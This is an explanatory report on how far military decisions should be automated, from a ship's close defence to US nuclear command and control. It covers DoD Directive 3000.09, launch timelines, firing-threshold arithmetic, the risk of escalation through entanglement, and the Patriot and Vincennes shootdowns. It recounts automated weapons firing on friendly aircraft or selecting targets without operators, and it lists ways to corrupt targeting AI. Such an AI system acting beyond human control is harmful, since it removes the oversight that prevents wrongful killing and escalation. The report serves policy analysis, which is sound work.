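# Where to draw the line on automation in military decisions, from tactical targeting to nuclear command and control

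## Which military decisions can be automated, and what does a nuclear launch involve?

Military automation is the use of machines for work in war that soldiers and commanders would otherwise do, such as watching for an attack, tracking the attacker, choosing targets and firing. Since the Cold War, warships have carried guns with a fully automatic mode for stopping incoming missiles. Newer software suggests targets to headquarters staff or summarizes intelligence for them. In the US nuclear command system, machines raise the first alarm of a missile attack, people judge whether the alarm is real, and only the president can order a launch. Governments, officers, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much of this work machines should do without a person, partly because they use the same words in different senses.

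### Levels of command

Armed forces sort decisions into three levels by how much of a war they affect. Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether a frigate's crew should shoot down a drone on its radar. Operational decisions concern a campaign of many engagements. For instance, a headquarters that wants to cut off an army's supplies decides which bridges, depots and rail junctions to hit over three weeks, and in what order. At the strategic level, leaders decide the course of a war or the survival of a state, including whether to use a nuclear weapon.

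The same weapon can serve decisions at different levels. A cruise missile strike on a depot may be one item in a campaign plan, while using the same missile against another country's leadership is a strategic act.

### One engagement, step by step

The frigate's response to the drone follows a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain. The ship's radar picks up an echo (detect). Software links successive echoes and works out the object's height, speed and heading (track). Then the crew needs to know what the object is, based on whether it answers a friendly transponder query, whether it keeps to an airline route and what signals it gives off (identify). A person or a program chooses whether to shoot (decide). A computer calculates where the interceptor and the drone will meet, and the interceptor steers itself there (fire). The last step is to check whether the drone is falling or still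 flying (assess). If it is still flying, the crew may shoot again.

Machines commonly detect and track targets and steer weapons, and they help with identification and assessment. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a weapon may perform nearly every step by itself and still count as only semi-autonomous. It may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Target selection, which the directive defines as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", must stay with the operator. Most of the argument about autonomy at the tactical level therefore concerns target selection.

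### Automation, autonomy and learning

Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes such systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Missile-warning systems rely on this kind of rule-based software to work out from sensor data that a missile has taken off and where it is heading. Human operators then validate the result. Planners of nuclear systems have preferred software whose reasoning they can follow, predict and verify.

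Autonomy depends on whether a person or the weapon picks the target once the weapon is switched on, and it doesn't require sophisticated technology. A weapon that homes in on radar emissions can pick its targets using fixed rules. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

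A learning system gets its rules from training, either on examples or by trial and error, rather than from a programmer. It need not be autonomous. For example, a drone may recognise tanks with a learned image classifier while its operator approves every strike. Engineers can freeze a trained system before deployment or let it keep changing during use, which is called online learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and shifts towards those that lead to more reward, can work either way.

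### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the weapon cannot attack until that person approves, and on the loop when the weapon proceeds unless the person stops it. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces the first definition to a 2012 Pentagon policy under which an operator had to select and authorise each specific target. A person is out of the loop when nobody can intervene in time, so a supervisor with only half a second to press a stop button is in practice out of the loop, even if formally on it.

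The Pentagon's categories are similar to these. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is roughly a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, which is roughly a human in the loop.

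That definition depends on intention, so the same machine can fall into either category. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can fly the whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the Altius is reportedly an autonomous weapon by capacity and a semi-autonomous one by procedure. A change of procedure alone could therefore change its category. Similarly, under the directive, homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the targets they selected.

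"Specific target group" is also imprecise. The directive gives the example of a particular formation of enemy tanks and excludes a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive's text does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, a question raised in Just Security. Cases like this lend some support to Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's view, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous.

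The directive requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase nobody has formally defined. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. In June 2026, a Senate committee tried to make the phrase more specific in a draft bill, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The bill would require weapons to let humans supervise them, intervene or stop them, and take manual control as a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

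The directive covers only weapon systems, and much military AI is software outside them. Decision-support software sorts information or proposes options while a person formally decides. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, which merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for operators at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The standing worry about such tools is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately.

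### Rules of engagement and the rule inside the machine

Rules of engagement are orders from human commanders on when, and against whom, their units may use force. For the frigate, they might allow fire at any aircraft that shows hostile intent inside a declared zone. The engagement rule, despite its similar name, is the rule inside the machine that turns sensor readings into "fire" or "hold". For the same frigate, it might be to fire if the object is within 20 kilometres, is closing at more than 150 metres per second and has not answered the transponder query.

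No sensor measures hostile intent, so someone has to choose readings that stand in for it. A machine can therefore apply its engagement rule correctly and still break the rules of engagement, for example by firing on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The U.S. Department of Defense treats the two separately. People who operate these weapons must follow the applicable rules of engagement, while reviewers must check that a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", together with its planned use, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Reviewers can read that logic line by line in fixed automation, but in a learned system it is usually spread across a large set of numbers. If the system keeps learning during use, the logic may also change after the review.

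### How the United States would launch nuclear weapons

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack and carry out a leader's nuclear decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026) describes what engineers call the always/never rule, which requires NC3 to ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

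Preparation for a nuclear launch starts years before any crisis. A president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails, and military planners turn it into strike options, which lawyers check against the law of armed conflict. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) draws on interviews with a former commander of US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, to describe how planners keep these options current. If Russia dismantles some missile silos, for example, the planners take them off the target list.

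Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket engine almost immediately. Ground stations process the data and send it to NORAD, Strategic Command and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can detect long-range missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch.

**Assessment.** Warning teams judge how confident they are that an attack is under way. They look for agreement between two independent sources that work on different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, because a fault that affects one is unlikely to affect the other. The military calls this dual phenomenology. Waiting for both sources takes time, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might order a launch before radar data is available.

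Officers bring increasingly senior people onto a secure conference call. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. Advisers describe the threat, and once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference.

In a nuclear launch, the president may choose a prepared option, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait. The president may seek advice but does not have to. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must, however, refuse an illegal order.

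**Authentication.** A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a briefcase with the strike options and communications equipment. The president proves his identity to the command center with a code on a card known as the "biscuit", but the code does not unlock any weapon.

**Transmission.** The command center can take as little as a minute to turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Submarines receive it by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater, so they don't have to surface.

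**Crews.** Launch officers check that the order is authentic by comparing the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50, and they "vote" by turning keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused. A submarine launch requires four officers to take part. The crews have almost no information about why the president gave the order, so any human judgment about whether an attack is real has to come earlier, from the warning teams, the conference and the president.

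### The minutes available

Missiles from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that. For US weapons to leave before the attack lands, detection, assessment, conference, decision and launch must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. The table lists its approximate times and Knight-Boyle's.

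| Clock | Time | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the attacker's launch | Almost at once | Satellites detect the heat |
| | A few minutes | The president may get the call |
| | About 10 minutes | Radars can pick up long-range missiles |
| | About 15 minutes | Missiles from nearby submarines may arrive |
| | About 30 minutes | Missiles from Russian territory arrive |
| After the president's order | About 1 minute | The command center sends the message |
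| After the crews receive it | About 2 minutes | Land-based missiles can fire |
| | About 15 minutes | Submarine missiles can fire |

The two firing times come from Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, whom the Congressional Research Service (2024) also quotes as saying that the order cannot be reversed. Bombers can turn back, but missiles in flight cannot be recalled or disarmed. If an attack from the sea took 15 minutes to arrive, sending the message and firing the land-based missiles would alone take about a fifth of that time.

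Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before its warheads arrive. The option exists mainly because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos and might not survive a large strike. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first nuclear explosions and "ride out" for waiting until the first strike is over. The Congressional Research Service instead uses "launch under attack" for a prompt launch before most of the warheads have exploded. The United States does not disclose which response it would choose, and Hays says its plans contain elements of all of them.

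A second-strike capability means having forces that can survive an attack and then retaliate. The United States relies mainly on submarines for this, because an enemy cannot easily find them, and to a lesser degree on bombers that leave their bases early in a crisis. A submarine needs 15 minutes to fire, compared with two for a silo, but it does not have to fire before the incoming warheads land. It does need an order, so someone with the authority to give one must survive, along with a means of reaching the submarines. The United States therefore keeps a flying command post ready to take off within minutes, and a second type of aircraft that can relay orders to submarines and launch the land-based missiles itself. In Britain, each prime minister also writes letters to the submarine captains with instructions in case all contact is lost. Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent.

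## How does the cost of a machine error grow from a single shot to a nuclear strike?

An engagement rule can lead to firing at something harmless or holding fire during a real attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* explains that nuclear warning systems likewise produce both false alerts and missed signals, because their sensors give imperfect information. A more cautious rule produces fewer false alerts but misses more attacks. How cautious it should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

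### The firing threshold

Suppose a ship's crew or computer estimates the probability p that an approaching object is a real threat. A wrongful shot causes harm F, and a wrongful failure to fire causes harm M. Correct decisions count as zero harm, so F and M measure only the extra harm from being wrong.

If the ship fires, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Firing is the better choice when

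pM > (1 − p)F

Adding pF to both sides gives p(F + M) > F, so the ship should fire only when

p > F / (F + M)

Charles Elkan (2001) derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any software that sorts cases into two classes. He points out that it can make sense to act as if the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

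Two invented cases, with costs in lives, show how far the threshold can move. In one, a ship with a crew of 300 sees an object that could be a missile or a small aircraft with ten people aboard. If the missile would kill the whole crew, F is 10, M is 300 and the threshold is 10/310, or about 3%. The ship should therefore fire even at an object that is probably harmless. At a 5% chance of a missile, holding fire costs 15 lives on average and firing costs 9.5. (The calculation leaves out law and ethics, which may forbid a shot that the arithmetic favours.)

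In the other case, a warning system reports a nuclear attack on a state whose submarines would survive it. A wrongful launch would start a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, so F is 100 million. M is much smaller because the warheads already on their way would kill the same people whether or not the state launched. M includes only what the state loses by retaliating later, such as the extra damage the enemy can do once the state's silo missiles are destroyed. If that loss is 1 million lives, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. Even at 95% certainty, launching would cause 5 million avoidable deaths on average, compared with 950,000 for waiting.

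*Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, similarly argues that the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether or not it can launch early, so the option of launching early makes nuclear use more likely only when the warning is false. Advocates of automated launch reply that waiting would lead to far more than 1 million deaths. The table shows how much the threshold would fall if they were right, and how much the ship's threshold would rise if the object might be an airliner.

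| Illustrative case | F (lives) | M (lives) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ship; object may be a small aircraft | 10 | 300 | 3% |
| Ship; object may be a full airliner | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| Nuclear retaliation; waiting costs little | 100 million | 1 million | 99% |
| Nuclear retaliation; waiting costs 25 times more | 100 million | 25 million | 80% |

The formula treats p as known, but a machine can only estimate it and may be badly wrong. The policy group ARI warns in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. Suppose a system reports 99.5% when the evidence supports only 90%. The ship would fire in either case, so the error changes nothing. A nuclear force would launch when it should have waited, raising expected deaths from 900,000 to 10 million. A high threshold therefore helps little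 unless the machine's probabilities are accurate near 100% and account for how rare nuclear attacks are.

Working at the US National Defense University, Standley, Nuño and Sharpe applied the same reasoning to attack warnings in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*. They estimated the harm from inaction using the death tolls of past wars and asked how reliable a warning would have to be to justify a response. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation could be of any size. They made an exception for an attack whose size the sensors can confirm, such as ten missiles that can each kill at most a million people. They extrapolated their death tolls for nuclear war from conventional wars, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But their conclusion depends mostly on the harm from a wrongful launch having no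 obvious upper limit.

### How small risks add up

A machine used for guard duty every day has many opportunities to make an error. If the chance of an error is 0.1% a day and each day is independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. Over ten years, it is about 97%. To keep the yearly chance down to 1%, the daily chance would have to be about one in 36,000.

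Whether a 0.1% chance of error each day is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does. If every error kills ten people, the system kills about four people a year on average, which a navy at war might accept to protect its ships. If every error starts a war that kills 100 million, the average is more than 36 million deaths a year. These averages also leave out that the navy can fix the system after its first error, while a state might not survive its first mistaken nuclear launch.

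*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk of a US or Russian launch in response to a false warning. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to a failure, and gives each event a range of probabilities. For example, a false alarm has to look serious enough to reach the leaders, and the leaders have to decide to launch. The median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If the yearly risk stayed the same for 50 years, the chance of at least one such launch would be 36% at the median, 1% at the low end and 97% at the high end.

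That range is too wide to establish how dangerous the existing arrangements are. The estimates also rest on American false-alarm records from 1977 to 1983, and Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on the overall trends than on particular values. Still, decades without an accidental nuclear war are weak evidence of safety, because even a 1% annual risk would leave a 60% chance of avoiding one for 50 years.

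### What changes besides the death toll

A ship's captain can hold fire after a wrongful shot, and a headquarters that has bombed the wrong depot can take similar targets off the next day's list. These steps cannot undo the deaths, but they can keep the error from spreading. Standley and colleagues use bombers as their example of a response to an uncertain warning because bombers, unlike nuclear missiles, can be recalled in flight.

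The time available to correct a mistake is longest between the tactical and nuclear levels. A ship may have seconds, a campaign headquarters may have hours or days, and a president deciding on a nuclear strike may have less than ten minutes. Speed is thus a good argument for automating a ship's defences and a weaker one for automating a campaign. At the nuclear level, governments can create more time. Barrett and colleagues estimated what would happen if the United States and Russia both kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so. Missiles would take longer to arrive, so officers would have longer to identify a false alarm. The estimated median yearly risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

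Engineers can test an air-defence system on practice targets and many recorded radar tracks, but there is far less data on nuclear crises. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports a common concern that there have been too few such crises to train AI systems effectively. Human analysts have the same difficulty. The model by Barrett and colleagues puts the most likely rate at one crisis every 50 years, counting the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as the only case.

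Enemies respond to errors at every level, but the response matters more as the stakes rise. In a tactical fight, an enemy who discovers a weakness in a machine will exploit it. ARI lists jamming, corrupted training data and behaviour designed to fool the sensors as methods. In the nuclear example, a large part of F comes from the enemy's retaliation, so the cost of a wrongful launch depends on a decision the launching state does not control. Even a reversible step can be dangerous. Standley and colleagues describe a false alarm that sends bombers into the air. The other side sees them coming and has to decide whether to launch on warning itself.

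It may also be hard to persuade an enemy that a machine's error was an accident. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trust between states suffers when a government cannot explain why its system failed or guarantee that it won't fail again. A government can dismiss an officer who fired by mistake, but if software made the mistake, the government may have thousands of copies with the same fault.

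Because of those copies, the harm from an error also depends on the number of identical machines, not only on the level of command. If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target on a mission, and their errors are independent, an average of one drone per mission will do so, and more than five will do so on only about one mission in 2,000. If all 100 share a fault that appears in 1% of missions, the average is the same, but on those missions all 100 attack the wrong target.

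Human soldiers also make shared mistakes, for example when they all receive the same false report, but they interpret it differently, and some may hesitate. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argues in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that removing the person from the loop changes the kind of risk as well as its size. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he describes a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others of the same type do the same. Defense One (2015) contrasts this with the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft but had operators close enough to switch it off before it could shoot down another.

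### When a tactical strike has nuclear consequences

This suggests that automation should be more restricted at each higher level. The main objection is that the levels are not separate. A missile battery, a drone or a target list may affect an enemy's nuclear forces even if no one has made a strategic decision.

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen used the case of NATO's northern flank to warn that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they neither intended nor wanted. His later book *Inadvertent Escalation* examined how ordinary military operations could create pressure to use nuclear weapons. Such escalation is called inadvertent because the side whose attack creates the pressure does not intend to start a nuclear war.

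The danger is greatest when the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which analysts call entanglement. One satellite, for example, may carry orders to both tanks and nuclear submarines. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), James Acton argued that entanglement was becoming more dangerous for China, Russia and the United States, because non-nuclear weapons were getting better at reaching command systems and all three countries planned to attack those systems in a conventional war. He added that the American nuclear command system, and probably the Chinese and Russian ones, relied increasingly on shared equipment, and that the United States had cut backup equipment to save money after the Cold War. An attacker might hit a shared radar to blind an enemy's air defences, and the enemy might mistake this for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

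In May 2024, for example, Ukrainian drones attacked two radar sites that Russia uses to detect incoming ballistic missiles, according to *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024). Satellite images showed damage to at least one radar at Armavir, east of Crimea. At Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, they showed signs of fire but no visible damage to the radar. A Ukrainian intelligence source said the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned, and a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical response".

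Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, judged that Ukraine had gained little from attacking Russia's early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk. The Armavir radar could see only a small part of the war zone, and the Orsk radar was too far away to help Russian operations there. Russia had other sensors, so the damage probably did not weaken its warning system much. But Russia might expect further attacks, or believe that Washington had ordered these. Its published doctrine allows nuclear use in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command system. Acton thought such a response unlikely. He was more concerned that Russia might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, or that a state with less trust in its sensors might launch on a false warning.

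Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the drones made a mistake. They appear to have gone where Ukraine sent them, so a perfect target-recognition system would not have removed the risk. This is a gap in the threshold formula, which considers only whether the target is what it seems to be. To fill it, let E be the expected cost of escalation from firing, whether or not the shot is correct. Firing now costs E + (1 − p)F, and the threshold becomes

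p > (F + E) / (F + M)

A radar may be guiding missiles at 300 friendly soldiers, with F at 10 and M at 300, as in the ship example. If attacking it has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, E is 100 lives and the threshold rises from 3% to 35%. If the chance is one in 100,000, E is 1,000 and the threshold is above 100%, so no degree of certainty about the target could justify the attack. The threshold reaches 100% at a chance of three in a million, and nobody can measure a probability that small.

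Some analysts think the true figure is close to zero. Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, dispute the idea that a state under pressure must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. Its leaders could also surrender, negotiate, fight on with conventional weapons or move their submarines and mobile missiles to safety. Launching against a country with a second-strike capability would invite the nuclear attack they feared. They may also have no time to launch. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes, probably too little time for a government to identify it, consult its leaders and launch. Kroenig and Massa find no nuclear escalation of this kind in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan.

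They even suggest that entanglement can make war less likely, because it gives an attacker more targets to destroy in a disarming first strike. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal model of such wars, supports the related point that the risk of nuclear escalation can help deter a conventional war by making it worse for everyone involved. The model also implies that some states may need to spend more on conventional forces because of this risk, and others less.

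Their argument is persuasive against the claim that a leader would calmly choose to start a nuclear war after losing a radar, but it is weaker against the possibility of a mistake. A damaged warning system makes it harder to check a false alarm against a second sensor, and a leader who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way will think war has already begun. Kroenig and Massa accept that alerts and delegated launch authority could plausibly lead to an accident. The historical record cannot rule out a small risk, since a handful of crises would probably pass without a nuclear war whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million.

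The six-minute calculation also depends on people making the decision. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that automated responses and delegated authority could in theory make a launch possible in that time, though they say no nuclear-armed state has such a plan. Most of the alternatives they list, such as negotiating or waiting to see whether the bomber attacks, require someone with the time and authority to choose them. Automating a nuclear launch would therefore remove much of what makes entanglement look safe in their account.

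A more recent case shows how little time there can be to identify an incoming missile. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistani targets. Su and colleagues describe these missiles as having AI-based guidance and target recognition. One strike hit the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, which fits the view of Kroenig and Massa. But Su and colleagues also think that having so little time gives Pakistan an incentive to use more AI to react faster.

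If both sides did that, they might not have time to intervene when their systems reacted to each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the danger to a flash crash, in which trading programs respond to one another's sales and prices collapse within minutes. Testing each system separately might not reveal the problem, because it arises only when the systems interact.

For now, AI is more likely to influence the choice of a radar target than the decision to launch a nuclear missile. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon is prioritising planning, intelligence analysis and other work outside nuclear operations, and that it has used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran. Software that ranks radars by their value to enemy air defences will leave E out unless someone has specified which radars also warn of nuclear attack. Acton's 2019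 proposals for human planners apply here too. He wanted a senior official to be responsible for making the armed forces aware of these risks and for ensuring that war plans took them into account before a conflict began.

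## When may a weapon choose its own target, and what has gone wrong?

Armed forces have long let machines choose targets and fire in close defence, mainly because incoming missiles leave people almost no time to act. The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is near. The distance in kilometres at which the radar can first see it is about

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

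where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second in about 30. The Phalanx, an automatic gun on many American and allied warships, fires only over the last 1.5 kilometres or so, which the slower missile crosses in five seconds.

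Close-defence weapons also fire at objects such as missiles, which have nobody aboard. Few other things fly fast and low towards a warship, so a simple engagement rule can usually identify a missile. The crew can switch the gun on when it expects an attack and off afterwards. Holding fire can be deadly. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby.

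This case for automation depends on the machine distinguishing missiles from crewed aircraft. In Iraq in 2003, an American air-defence system failed to do so.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a ground-based missile system. Its crew can approve each launch or set the system to fire by itself unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

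On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British board of inquiry, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they had to cover many missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

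The crew believed a missile was coming at them, and they had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The board found that Patriot crews had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Two days later, the pilot of an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar because he thought an enemy radar had locked on to him, but nobody died.

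Paul Scharre reconstructs the other fatal shootdown, on 2 April, in *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot battery near Karbala displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between Patriot radars close together. The launchers were on standby and could not fire, and an officer ordered the crew to make them ready. The officer meant this as preparation, but the control computer was in automatic mode and launched two interceptors as soon as the launchers became available. They shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

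The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot investigation in January 2005. It judged the system's record against missiles a substantial success. Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and other sensors confirmed eight of the hits. The board blamed the shootdowns on a chain of failures, and it identified three main weaknesses:

- Transponder-based identification of friendly aircraft worked badly. Earlier exercises had exposed the problem, but nobody had fixed it.
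- Batteries could not combine their radar pictures well with those of other units, so a crew could be very much alone on the battlefield.
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but the sky over Iraq was full of friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period the board examined, and there were only nine missiles. Software that caught all nine but mistook one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile would produce about four false alarms, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be for friendly aircraft. If it mistook one flight in 1,000, that share would rise to more than four-fifths. A classifier that performs very well on a test range can therefore be dangerous where real targets are rare.

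The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. A person was already in the loop when the Tornado was shot down, but nearly everything that person knew about the aircraft came from the same machine, so approval added little protection. When the Hornet was shot down, people thought they still had a decision to make, but the machine was already free to fire.

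### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

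Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His team compared the recorded Aegis data with what the crew remembered and had reported to one another.

| | Aegis recordings | What members of the crew believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Height | Climbing steadily, above 12,000 feet | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Transponder | Civilian code | Military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

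The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator had pointed the ship's transponder query at the airliner as it left the airport and had not moved the query area as the airliner flew away, so the equipment could pick up a military aircraft still on the ground. Someone identified the airliner as an F-14, and later reports fitted that belief. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment" and thought stress had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data.

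The displays made the mistake easier. The large screens did not show height, so operators had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. One later explanation for the false reports of a descent is that the ships' data network had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who typed the old number would have read the American aircraft's height. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly, but its design did not reliably get that measurement to the person who needed it.

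The captain, Will Rogers, heard that a fighter was diving towards his ship. American ships had broadcast warnings and got no answer, but most of the warnings were on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Rogers authorised the launch. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat.

The Patriot inquiries suggest giving people more control over the machine, but the Vincennes case is evidence that people should sometimes defer to it. Flight 655 would have survived under an engagement rule that required a descending track and no civilian code, but not under one that allowed fire at any unidentified aircraft that closed on the ship and ignored warnings. Aegis could measure the airliner's course, but its radar could not show that it was an Airbus. Automation would have helped only if the designers had anticipated this situation and chosen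 the right rule.

In both the Tornado and Vincennes cases, a second source of information that the crew could check in the time available would have been a better safeguard. The Tornado's transponder was broken, and the Patriot battery had no good link to other units. The Vincennes's computers held the airliner's correct height and civilian code, the ship carried a timetable of commercial flights, and the crew of a nearby frigate disagreed with its assessment, but the Vincennes's crew did not put these together in time.

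### Target selection by drones in Ukraine

Drones in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous because both armies jam radio signals. A pilot often loses the link in the last few hundred metres, as the drone dives, but software can keep the drone on its target without the link. Kateryna Bondar, in a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs fewer than two drones per hit on average, down from five to ten.

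A drone counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition if its pilot has already picked the target, even when nobody can call it back. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopters attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and each drone had software that let it correct its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Because the aircraft at those airfields included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, the attack risked escalation even though humans had selected the targets, as did the attacks on Russia's warning radars a year earlier.

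Russia may have gone further. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming blocks all radio contact. The evidence comes mostly from Russia's enemy, and even if the drone can select its own targets, that does not prove it did so on a particular mission. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya hunting retreating forces without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that these drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

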